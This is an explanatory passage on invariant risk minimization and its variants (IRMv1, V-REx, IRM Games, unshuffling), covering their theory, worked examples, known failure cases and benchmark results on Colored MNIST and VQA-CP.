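Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the penalty by multiplying the average derivatives of two independent batches from the same environment. To form the batches, their program shuffles the environment's data and splits it into even-numbered and odd-numbered examples. The estimate is unbiased because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, which is (E[g])² in this case. A single estimate may be negative, although the true penalty never is.

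### From the training environments to new ones

A zero penalty concerns only the training environments. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021), a doctoral thesis that extends the IRM paper, sets out what else is needed to guarantee a low loss in other environments. Suppose that the label probabilities given the features differ by at most δ between any two environments in ℰ_all, that the expected training loss is at most η for every value of the features, and that no single loss exceeds C. Then the expected loss in any environment is at most η + Cδ. For example, if the error rate in training is at most 25% for every feature value and δ is 0.02, the error rate is at most 27% in any environment. Nobody can check δ for environments that do not exist yet, so it remains an open question when invariance in the training environments carries over to all the others.

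For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues give an answer. They assume that

Y = Z₁γ + ε
X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

where the hidden variables Z₁ have a stable relation to the label, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The variables Z₂ may be correlated with everything, including the noise, in ways that change between environments. The model receives only X, a linear mixture of the two, and S must be such that a linear map can recover Z₁ from X. Unlike the theory of invariant causal prediction (ICP), the theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention, and the stable variables need not be among the observed ones.

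Let d be the number of observed variables and r the rank of the representation Φ, which is the number of independent linear features it keeps. The theorem requires more than

d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position". If one linear classifier on top of Φ is then optimal in every training environment, it is optimal in every environment in ℰ_all.

General position means that the environments differ in enough independent ways. Formally, for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

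qₑ = E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ]

from the training environments must span more than d − r dimensions. The proof shows why this is the right condition. Suppose the learned predictor were not the true stable one, and let x be the difference between their weights. For the classifier to be optimal in environment e, Φ has to map qₑ to zero. A representation of rank r maps only d − r dimensions to zero, but the vectors qₑ span more than that, so the learned predictor must be the true one after all.

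Two random halves of one dataset fail this condition, because they have the same distribution and produce the same vector qₑ. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the condition holds with probability 1 if the covariance matrices of enough environments are drawn from a continuous distribution. Real environments are not drawn this way. Two hospitals in the same city may be nearly identical, and the theorem does not establish how many examples are needed to detect a small difference between them.

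The required number of environments is large. With ten observed variables, a representation that keeps one feature needs more than 19 environments, and one that keeps five needs more than 7. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, a linear representation with 28 features needs more than 784. Keeping more features lowers the requirement, but a feature can be added only if the best classifier stays the same across environments. Some problems can also be solved with fewer environments than the theorem requires. In the X₁–Y–X₂ example, d is 2 and r is 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, yet two were enough to single out X₁ and the zero predictor.

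### What remained unproved for nonlinear models

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to repeat the argument for neural networks, with each environment's condition removing one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. The thesis contains a nonlinear theorem that assumes general position, which Arjovsky calls mostly illustrative. The theorem needs about q/p environments for a model with q parameters and p features, so a network with a million parameters and 100 features would need about 10,000.

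The thesis has a more encouraging result for a narrow family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. A discrete hidden cause determines a binary label, up to random flips, and the label determines a binary effect, such as the colour, with a flip rate that depends on the environment. The input is any invertible function of the cause and the effect. Arjovsky proves that, with just two environments and almost any pair of flip rates, any representation with the same expected label in both environments must discard the effect, however flexible the model is.

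This proof uses the full invariance condition, but the IRMv1 penalty tests a weaker one. A zero derivative shows only that multiplying all the predictions by one number would not reduce the error. A nonlinear adjustment could still reduce it in one environment but not in another. The zero representation, for example, has no penalty even if the average label differs between environments. The training error usually rules out that representation, but Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether other non-invariant predictors could make both terms small. Later work found some that do. For instance, *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that the penalty cannot distinguish between solutions that reach zero training loss.

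Replacing the dummy with a nonlinear classifier would make the check stricter, but the risk would generally no longer be convex in the classifier. A zero gradient might then occur at a saddle point, where a better classifier still exists. Arjovsky describes constructing a penalty for nonlinear classifiers as a completely open problem.

A model that is too simple causes the opposite problem. If Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean zero, X is the only cause of Y, but the only invariant linear predictor is zero. For such cases, the students in the paper's dialogue recommend lowering λ through cross-validation and falling back on ERM.

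### The 2019 experiments

The first experiment enlarges the X₁–Y–X₂ example to ten causes and ten effects. Arjovsky and colleagues built eight versions by varying whether an orthogonal matrix mixes the observed variables, whether a hidden variable influences the causes, the label and the effects, and whether the noise that changes between environments is in the label or in the effects. Each run used three training environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5, and 1,000 samples. They also used the third environment to choose λ.

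*Invariant Risk Minimization* compared the estimated weights on the causes with their true values, and the estimated weights on the effects with zero, their correct value. IRM was more accurate than ERM in all eight versions of the experiment, usually by orders of magnitude. ICP rejected most variables as possible causes, so its errors were small on the effects but large on the causes.

The result against ERM is strong evidence that the penalty can find stable linear relations when the data contain them. The comparison with ICP is less even because seven of the eight versions break ICP's assumptions by mixing the variables, adding a hidden common cause or changing the label noise. ICP's tests may then reject every set of variables and leave no predictor, while IRM still returns an approximate answer. The four versions with a hidden common cause also violate IRM's assumptions, but IRM still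 gave the most accurate weights in them.

The second experiment used Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but the relation reverses in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method and report these average accuracies:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
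| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that the best general rule would reach, so the network had probably memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM's training accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. That was within about six points of the test accuracy of a network given images without colour, even though IRM was trained without specifying that colour was the problem.

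The IRM network still relied partly on colour. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between the training environments and the test, compared with half a point for the network trained without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the different environments were much closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples there. Some of the curves had shapes that no linear classifier could match, so a nonlinear check might have done better.

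Arjovsky and colleagues point out that another method, matching the distribution of features separately for each label, could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the digit shapes and label frequencies are the same in every environment. They expect this method to fail if the mix of digits changes from one environment to another, but the experiment did not vary the mix.

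## Where invariant risk minimization fails even with correct environment labels

Within two years of the IRM paper, two groups analyzed the method on small, fully specified problems. They assumed correct environment labels and, in their main results, unlimited data, so the failures they found come from the method itself. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, cites both analyses in conceding that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". One reason Lopez-Paz gives is that a label supplies only a few bits of information per example, which leaves many possible mechanisms open.

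### Too few environments for the spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a label y that is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Two groups of hidden features accompany it:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I)
z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

The feature groups z_c and z_e are both Gaussian, with means that change sign with the label. The features in z_c are invariant because their parameters, μ_c and σ_c, are the same in every environment, while the d_e features in z_e are spurious because μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment. The model receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f maps different feature values to different inputs.

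Suppose f is linear and there are E training environments. If E is greater than d_e, then apart from exceptional cases, every useful linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores z_e. If E is at most d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses z_e also satisfies the constraint and has lower error than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes error among the predictors that satisfy its constraint, so in this second case it will rely on spurious features.

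Two spurious features and two environments are enough to see why. Let both features have variance 1, with means (1, 2) in one environment and (2, 1) in the other. The best weight on a Gaussian feature with mean ±m and variance v is 2m/v, so the best weight on the first feature alone is 2 in one environment and 4 in the other. The sum of the two features, however, has mean ±3 and variance 2 in both environments, and its best weight is 3 in both. The sum therefore passes IRM's test. If there is also one invariant feature with mean ±1 and variance 1, and the labels are equally common, the error rates are:

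| Predictor uses | Both training environments | New environment with spurious means (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of spurious features | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Both | 1.0% | 93.2% |

IRM would choose the last predictor. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would expose the problem, because there the best weight on the sum is only 2. No other useful combination of the two features passes in all three environments.

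With only the original two environments, changing the penalty would not help much. The predictor's output and the label have the same joint distribution in both, so any penalty that compares this distribution across environments is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM for similar reasons. The 2019 theorem requires more environments than theirs even in the best case, and far more when the input has many more dimensions than there are hidden features, as an image may. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that their threshold cannot be lowered. Photographs could easily have hundreds of spurious features, but few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

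### A nonlinear predictor that looks invariant

When f is nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost indistinguishable from the best invariant one during training. They draw a ball around the centre of each class in each training environment. Inside the balls, the representation keeps only the invariant features. Outside them, it keeps all the features, and the classifier on top is the one ERM would choose.

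This works because high-dimensional Gaussian data lie at a predictable distance from their mean. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, most examples are about 10 units from the mean, and at most about four in a million fall outside a ball of radius 14.1 around it. Inside the ball, the constructed predictor makes the same predictions as the best invariant predictor. The penalty shrinks with the square of the share of examples outside the ball, so multiplying it by even a very large λ adds little to the objective.

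In a new environment with class centres far from the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. For two training environments and new centres at least 44 units from the old ones, the bound implies that the predictor matches ERM on all but about 0.01% of examples. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

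The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn to ignore the spurious features only where it has training data, which seems unlikely in ordinary training. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a tiny penalty in training means invariance elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect good results if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, but in that case they expect ERM or worst-group training to do equally well. A bound in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it includes the distance from the new environment to the nearest training environment.

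### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments does not fix. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, the label suggested by the digit's shape and the label suggested by its colour. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in their version, compared with 25% in the original, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is now the better cue in training as well, so the problem should be easier.

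Take labels of +1 and −1 and the loss ½(f − y)². Let a be the prediction when shape and colour both suggest +1, and b the prediction when shape suggests +1 and colour suggests −1. The two opposite cases get −a and −b. If β is the error rate of colour, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so if they agree at two values of β, they agree at all of them. Adding environments with other values of β therefore removes no solutions. Comparing the coefficients of β shows that either a = b or a + b = 1.25. With a = b, the solutions are the zero predictor (a = b = 0) and the shape rule (a = b = 0.8). With a + b = 1.25, there are two more solutions, a = 0.956 with b = 0.294 and a = 0.294 with b = 0.956.

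The full IRM constraint allows only the zero predictor and the shape rule. As λ grows, IRMv1 approaches whichever of the four solutions has the lowest training loss:

| Method | a | b | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited λ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

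(Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for the last ERM loss, but their predictions give 0.30.) IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and increasing λ makes this worse. IRMv1 selects the shape rule only if the average error rate of colour in training is between about 29% and 71%.

The penalty does not detect the problem because two errors cancel. When shape and colour both indicate +1, the predictor outputs 0.956, slightly above the average label, which is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, it outputs 0.294, well below the averages of 0.385 and 0.5. Multiplying every prediction by the same number would reduce one error but increase the other, and these effects balance, so the derivative is zero. An unrestricted classifier could correct each prediction separately, and it would need different corrections in the two environments.

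The failure affects the predictors' confidence but not their accuracy. All three choose between +1 and −1 by shape, so all three are right 90% of the time even when the colours reverse. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits. With the original error rates, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. The theoretical failure removed this advantage under the new error rates, where the two methods did about equally well.

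### Choosing badly among invariant predictors

Even the full constraint can lead to a poor choice of predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, U and V, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3U given U alone and 0.3V given V alone, but no predictor that uses both inputs is invariant. The distribution of U is the same in every environment, while V is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3.

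The rule 0.3U always has a loss of 0.47. 0.3V has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, so it is better wherever θ is negative. If all the training environments have negative θ, IRM selects 0.3V. But as θ approaches 1/3, V is almost always zero and therefore uninformative, and the loss of 0.3V rises to 0.50. The difference is small in this example. The general problem is that invariance fixes what a feature value means for the label, but not how often the informative values occur.

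Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to stay the same across environments would select U. But if the frequency of the label changes between environments, for example, no useful predictor can satisfy that requirement.

### Equalizing the risks, and other changes to the penalty

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) addresses both of these failures by penalizing differences in risk between environments. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, give its objective as

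minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · Var(Rᵉ(Φ)) over Φ

where the variance is taken over the training environments. In the two-bit example, the risk changes with β at the rate

½(a − b)(2 − 0.8(a + b))

The two risks are equal only if a = b or a + b = 2.5. Of the predictors that meet either condition, the shape rule has the lowest loss. With λ = 10,000, minimizing the objective gives a = 0.84 and b = 0.75. When colour is wrong 90% of the time, this predictor has a loss of about 0.19, compared with 0.30 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1 with unlimited λ.

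The name V-REx refers to extrapolating the training risks. The risk is linear in β, so the risk at β = 0.9 equals 14 times the risk at β = 0.25 minus 13 times the risk at β = 0.2. If the training risks are equal, the risk stays the same in any new environment whose distribution is a combination of the training distributions with weights that add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. Worst-group training gives a guarantee only for mixtures, where the weights cannot be negative.

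V-REx also helps choose between U and V. With training environments at θ = −0.10 and θ = −0.05, its objective is lower for the rule based on U than for the rule based on V once λ exceeds about 2,700.

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes V-REx as more stable in practice than IRM's gradient penalty. But V-REx assumes that a good predictor is about equally accurate in every environment, which is false in the X₁–Y–X₂ example, where Y is noisier in one environment. The rule "predict X₁" has errors of 10 and 20. The only linear rule with equal errors copies the gauge, X₂, and has an error of 1 in both environments. With a large λ, V-REx therefore relies entirely on the gauge. If the gauge sticks at 100, the error at σ² = 10 is 10,020, worse than ERM's 8,800.

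IRM Games enforces the constraint differently. It trains a separate classifier for each environment on the shared features and predicts with their average. At an equilibrium, changing only one environment's classifier cannot lower that environment's error. If the classifiers are flexible and no limit on their size interferes, the average must be optimal in every environment, which is the full IRM constraint.

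Reaching an equilibrium can be difficult. In the two-bit example, when shape suggests +1 and colour disagrees, the best prediction is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. If the two classifiers take turns adjusting their outputs so that the average matches the best prediction for their own environment, one output falls by 0.23 every round and the other rises by the same amount. Training can settle only if the designer limits the classifiers or the representation drops colour.

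IRM requires the average label for each feature value to be the same across environments. A reciprocal principle, MRI, instead requires this of the average output for each label. In the two-bit example, the average output for label +1 is a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1), which stays constant as β varies only if a = b, so MRI selects the shape rule. In the X₁–Y–X₂ example, the average of aX₁ + bX₂ given Y is (a/2 + b)Y at every noise level, so every linear predictor satisfies the condition and MRI does no better than ERM.

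| Condition enforced | Two-bit example | X₁–Y–X₂ example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero IRMv1 derivative | Relies on colour | Predicts X₁ |
| Full IRM constraint (the aim of IRM Games) | Follows shape | Predicts X₁ |
| Equal risks (V-REx) | Follows shape | Copies the gauge |
| Equal average output for each label (MRI) | Follows shape | Same as ERM |

Pareto variants treat the training error and several penalties as separate objectives, and look for a solution where no objective can improve without making another worse. Combining the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties works for the two-bit example, where only the shape rule and the zero predictor satisfy both. In the X₁–Y–X₂ example, no linear predictor satisfies both penalties, so the result depends on how the method balances them. Choosing a penalty therefore means assuming something about what stays the same across environments. For example, someone who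 expects the amount of noise to vary between hospitals has a reason to avoid V-REx.

### When a network memorizes the training labels

All these calculations use exact expected losses. On a finite training set, a large network can also defeat the penalties by fitting every label. Under squared error, the IRMv1 derivative is proportional to the average of f(f − y). If f equals y on every training example, this average is zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses. The training risks are also zero, so the V-REx penalty is zero too. With cross-entropy, both penalties are close to zero once the network is confidently right on every example.

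In Colored MNIST, a network could classify most images by colour and memorize the exceptions. Both penalties would be close to zero on the training images, but the network would fail when the colours reversed. Correct environment labels don't prevent this. Measuring the penalty on images held out from training would reveal the problem, because the network has not memorized the exceptions among them. Smaller models and earlier stopping also help, but they reduce accuracy somewhat.

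SparseIRM limits how many features the network may use throughout training. With fewer features, the network has less capacity to memorize exceptions, so the invariance penalty can influence which features it keeps. If the limit is too loose, the network can still memorize, and if it is too tight, the network loses useful invariant features.

Information-bottleneck versions of IRM add a term that penalises the amount of information in the representation, often approximated by its variance. They are most useful when the invariant features predict the label perfectly. If the shape of the animal is enough to classify every photograph, a network that uses only shape and one that uses both shape and grass can both reach zero error and zero IRM penalty. The extra term then favours the simpler representation. But if grass alone also predicted every training label, the term could favour grass instead.

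A related method penalizes only the representation's conditional entropy given the label, which is the information that remains in it once the label is known. On Colored MNIST, this penalty alone would favour colour, the wrong feature, because colour has lower conditional entropy than shape. Colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the pooled training examples, which gives 0.61 bits, while shape disagrees in 25%, which gives 0.81 bits. The method still needs an invariance penalty strong enough to outweigh this bias toward colour.

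### Batch size and the penalty weight

Sampling noise biases the estimated V-REx penalty upward even without memorization. In the two-bit example, the shape rule has the same true risk in both environments, so its true penalty is zero, but its loss has a variance of 0.23 across examples. With 100 examples per environment in each batch, its estimated penalty would average about 0.0012, which is about 38 times ERM's true penalty of 0.00003. Reducing that average to ERM's true penalty would take roughly 3,800 examples per environment in each batch. Multiplying the risk differences from two independent pairs of batches removes the bias, as it does for IRMv1, although single estimates remain noisy.

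A larger λ does not solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They change these figures slightly to imitate finite samples, so that shape, for example, is wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time. With unlimited λ, IRMv1 then returns the zero predictor, because no other predictor satisfies the conditions for all three environments exactly. With a fixed λ, more data brings the solution closer to the one for exact expectations. This suggests that λ should increase with dataset size, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

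In the 2019 Colored MNIST experiment, according to Kamath and colleagues, researchers tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. They did not tune ERM in the same way. The comparison therefore shows that good settings exist, but a practitioner without test data could not have chosen them this way. When Kamath and colleagues instead selected an IRMv1 model by its training objective, its test loss on the original problem was notably worse than that of always predicting zero.

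Lai and Wang approach the problem through total variation, a measure of how much a function changes that engineers use to remove noise from signals and images. IRMv1 averages the squared gradients from the different environments. Their version averages the absolute gradients and squares the result:

minimize E[R(w ∘ Φ)] + λ · (E[|∇R(w ∘ Φ)|])² over Φ

The expectations are taken over environments, and the gradient is with respect to the classifier w. If the gradients in two environments are 0 and 2, the IRMv1 penalty is 2 and the new penalty is 1, so one unusual environment has less influence on the new penalty. Both penalties are zero only when every gradient is zero. So if w is a single number, as in IRMv1, the new penalty still allows the colour-dependent solution in the two-bit example.

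In simulations with known environments, the new method improved only slightly on IRM. In one of the harder cases, the strength of the spurious feature was 0.999 in half of the training data and 0.9 in the other half. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 23.3% for ERM, 77.9% for IRM and 80.1% for the new method. The standard deviations over ten runs were 4.1 points for IRM and 4.8 for the new method, so the improvement is uncertain. On house prices, the new method's test error was 0.442, well below IRM's 0.817 but no better than ERM's 0.441.

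Lai and Wang also prove that a fixed λ is not enough in general to minimize the worst-case risk. Under their conditions, each representation has a λ that makes the objective equal the highest risk over all environments. Calculating this λ requires knowing the highest risk, which is unknown, so the theorem doesn't supply a value to use. Work from 2025 on total-variation IRM lets a second network adjust λ during training, which replaces the manual choice with a minimax problem. The 2024 guarantee also requires the set of training environments, after any expansion by the method, to contain every test environment.

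### How many environments and examples are enough

The number of environments IRM needs depends on what varies between them and on what counts as success. In the linear Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the number of environments must exceed the number of spurious features. In other problems, two can be enough. Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments with a finite set of inputs and labels, whose probabilities depend on a parameter of the environment. If this dependence is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, almost any two environments identify all the predictors that satisfy the full IRM constraint across the whole family.

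That result holds because a representation of a finite set of inputs only sorts them into groups, and there are finitely many ways to do so. It assumes the probabilities are known exactly, so it gives no estimate of how much data is needed to distinguish one grouping from another. It also depends on the smooth relationship between environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous but non-analytic family in which observing every environment in the first quarter of the range is not enough to identify what is invariant in the rest.

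Numbers alone are not enough either, because the environments also have to vary the right factors, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, do without invariant features altogether. They assume that training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution over environments, and that some classifier has an acceptable error in all of them. Their method chooses the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training environment. With n training environments, the share of new environments where its error exceeds the target τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

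(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Here d is the "domain shattering dimension", the size of the largest set of environments such that, however the set is split in two, some classifier has an error clearly below τ in every environment of one part and above τ in every environment of the other. When d is large, success in some environments is weak evidence of success in the rest. Apart from constants and logarithms, d = 10 and a failure share of 5% would require about 200 environments. The researchers also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly extended family of environments, so no algorithm could do much better in general.

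Ordinary ERM can fail in this setting. Suppose one classifier has 30% error in every environment, and another has 0% error in half of them and 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is 25%, even though its error exceeds a 30% target in half of the environments. But the guarantee for the worst-environment method covers only kinds of environment that the sampling process produces reasonably often. If that process almost never produces an environment with a stuck gauge, the method could fail in every such environment without violating the bound.

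These results assume enough examples in each environment. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, tries to calculate that number for ERM and obtains a requirement of the form

N ≥ A/E + B

where N is the number of examples per environment, E is the number of environments, and A and B depend on the target error and the complexity of the classifier. With the constants that Zheng uses for illustration and a target of 0.1, this gives about 142 examples in each of ten environments, and never fewer than 50 however many environments there are.

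The proof wrongly assumes that the best single classifier for the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers, each fitted to its own environment. The inequality goes the other way. If two environments assign opposite labels to the same inputs, separate classifiers can be perfect while any shared classifier is wrong half the time, however many examples there are. The proof therefore does not establish the formula, and Zheng reports no experiments. A trade-off between environments and examples is still plausible when one classifier suits all the environments.

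A companion paper, Zheng's *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), studies training with a penalty on the size of the predictor when examples are scarce. Its bound on the difference between training loss and expected loss depends on β, here the largest change in average loss when one environment's data are replaced. The proof rescales the error without rescaling β to match. The standard inequality for E independent environments gives β√(E ln(1/δ)/2), but Zheng's bound is smaller by a factor of E√N, where N is the number of examples per environment. With ten environments of 100 examples each, the bound is 100 times too small.

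Both of Zheng's bounds for new environments also include a term for how far the test distributions are from the training ones. Adding more examples from the same training environments doesn't change that term.

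## Dividing a dataset into environments by hand

Most datasets have no environment labels, so training for invariance on them requires partitioning them first. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, did this by hand and called it unshuffling. They claim that a well-chosen partition adds information that the joint distribution of inputs and labels doesn't contain. For example, the pooled Colored MNIST data don't show whether colour or shape will mislead a classifier later.

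The information missing from the pooled data may be a record, such as which group of annotators wrote a question, or a person's judgement. In their main experiment, Teney and colleagues divided questions by their wording, which anyone with the pooled data could do. But their reason for choosing wording over, say, the brightness of the picture had to come from outside the data.

### One classifier per environment

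The network has a shared feature extractor f_θ, which turns an input into a list of features, and a separate linear classifier Wₑ for each environment. Each example goes through the classifier of its own environment, and training minimizes

Σₑ Σᵢ ℓ(Wₑ f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · Var(Wₑ)

where i runs over the examples in environment e. With E environments and an average classifier W̄, the variance is

Var(Wₑ) = (1/E) Σₑ ‖Wₑ − W̄‖²

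A new environment has no classifier of its own, so at test time the network uses W̄.

Suppose the usual answer to questions about sport is "tennis" in one environment and "football" in another. The two classifiers would then fit their data best with different weights on a feature that detects the word "sport". The penalty increases the loss when the weights differ, which is meant to steer the feature extractor towards features that every classifier can use in the same way.

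IRMv1 has the same aim but checks only one derivative per environment. Teney and colleagues used a network with 512 features and about 2,000 possible answers, so their penalty compares about a million weights per environment. They report that training with this penalty was very stable, whereas others had found IRMv1 difficult to train.

### Measuring the distance between classifiers

Arjovsky and colleagues had rejected a penalty based on the distance between classifiers, because it can grow as the representation approaches the invariant solution. The variance penalty has the same problem if each classifier reaches the optimum for its own environment. In the X₁–Y–X₂ example with the representation (X₁, cX₂), which loses the gauge reading as c approaches 0, the best classifiers at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 have these variances:

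| c | Absolute variance | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute variance is the one defined above. The relative variance, which Teney and colleagues prefer, divides each classifier's distance from the average by the size of its weights:

(1/E) Σₑ (‖Wₑ − W̄‖₂ / ‖Wₑ‖₁)²

It stays bounded as c shrinks, but it still drops to zero only at c = 0, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

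In unshuffling, however, the classifiers are trained together with the features and under the penalty, so they may not reach those optima. The absolute variance is also a smooth function of the weights, and the jump in the table is not part of the training objective, so the objection does not apply in that form.

Avoiding the jump has a drawback, because the penalty depends on whether the classifiers are equal, not on whether they are optimal. The variance is zero whether both environments use the pooled regression on X₁ and X₂ or both use the rule "predict X₁", but the total error is 1.88 for the pooled regression and 30 for the rule. The objective is therefore lower for the pooled regression at every λ, even though the best weights differ between the environments. IRMv1 does penalize the pooled regression.

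In the 2021 conference version, *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Teney and colleagues concede that solutions to IRM also solve their problem but that the converse is false. They describe their evidence as only empirical. Features that aren't invariant can also minimize their objective, so any benefit must come from how the separate classifiers shape training or from averaging them.

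The absolute variance also has a rescaling problem like the one that led Arjovsky and colleagues to fix the classifier in IRMv1, but here the network can lower the variance by scaling its features up and its weights down. The classifiers can then disagree with almost no penalty. This rescaling does not change the relative variance, because the distances and the weights shrink by the same factor.

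Teney and colleagues prefer the relative version for a different reason. The size of the weights varies widely early in training, which made it hard to find one good λ for the absolute version. Their network may also have limited the loophole, because its hyperbolic tangent units only output values between −1 and 1. The relative variance has its own loophole. Two copies of one feature with weights of +50 and −50 cancel in every prediction, but they add 100 to the size of each classifier, which makes the relative differences look small.

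### Visual question answering and VQA-CP

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it and chooses an answer from a long list. People wrote the questions in the standard dataset, VQA v2, and their habits make many answers easy to guess without looking at the image. In the training data that Teney and colleagues used, for instance, the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is "tennis".

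VQA-CP ("changing priors") tests whether a model depends on such habits. Its creators sorted the questions of VQA v2 into 65 types by their first few words, grouped questions that shared both a type and an answer, and assigned each group at random to training or test. The answer frequencies for each type therefore differ between the two sets. In the test set, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "skiing".

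*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shares three of its six authors with the unshuffling paper. It found that the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. A program that used only the question's type and drew answers at random from the inverted training frequencies scored 83% on yes/no questions, higher than any published method the paper listed. The same program scored almost zero on "other" questions, whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, so the paper recommends judging methods on those questions alone.

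### Environments from question types

Teney and colleagues formed environments by distributing the 65 question types among them at random, splitting some types so that every environment had the same number of questions. Accuracy on the test set was highest with 15 environments, or about four types in each, and declined slightly with 18. They suggest that each of the 18 environments has too little data and variety. The mix of answers also begins to differ between environments when there are many of them. Random assignment of the types worked better than assignments that deliberately made the mix of answers either more similar or less similar across environments.

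They also tried environments that did not use the official types. They recorded which words each question contained, grouped similar questions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and distributed the clusters at random. The accuracies on "other" questions were:

| Training | Held-out training data | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 54.74% | 43.33% |
| Random environments | 53.34% | 43.51% |
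| Clustered questions | 54.10% | 46.35% |
| Question types | 53.87% | 47.60% |
| No variance penalty | 40.76% | 39.14% |
| Absolute variance penalty | 51.44% | 46.17% |

The random environments are the most informative control because they use the same network, penalty and averaging of classifiers, yet accuracy is within 0.2 points of ordinary training. The gain of 4.3 points with question types therefore depends on how the data were divided, not on the extra classifiers. Without the penalty, accuracy falls even on familiar data, presumably because averaging classifiers that were not trained to agree does not produce a good classifier.

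Averaging the predictions of several networks does not explain the gain either. On the full VQA-CP data, four ordinary networks together scored 46.44% on "other" questions, compared with 49.18% for four networks trained on unshuffled data.

VQA-CP changes the relation between question type and answer, and the best partition uses those same 65 types, so the control does not show that they would be a good choice without knowledge of the test. Teney and colleagues admit that using them somewhat defeats the purpose of the benchmark. The clustered version avoids the official types, but it scored higher when its clusters resembled them more closely. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that a partition aimed at another bias, such as one in the images, could succeed without any visible effect on VQA-CP.

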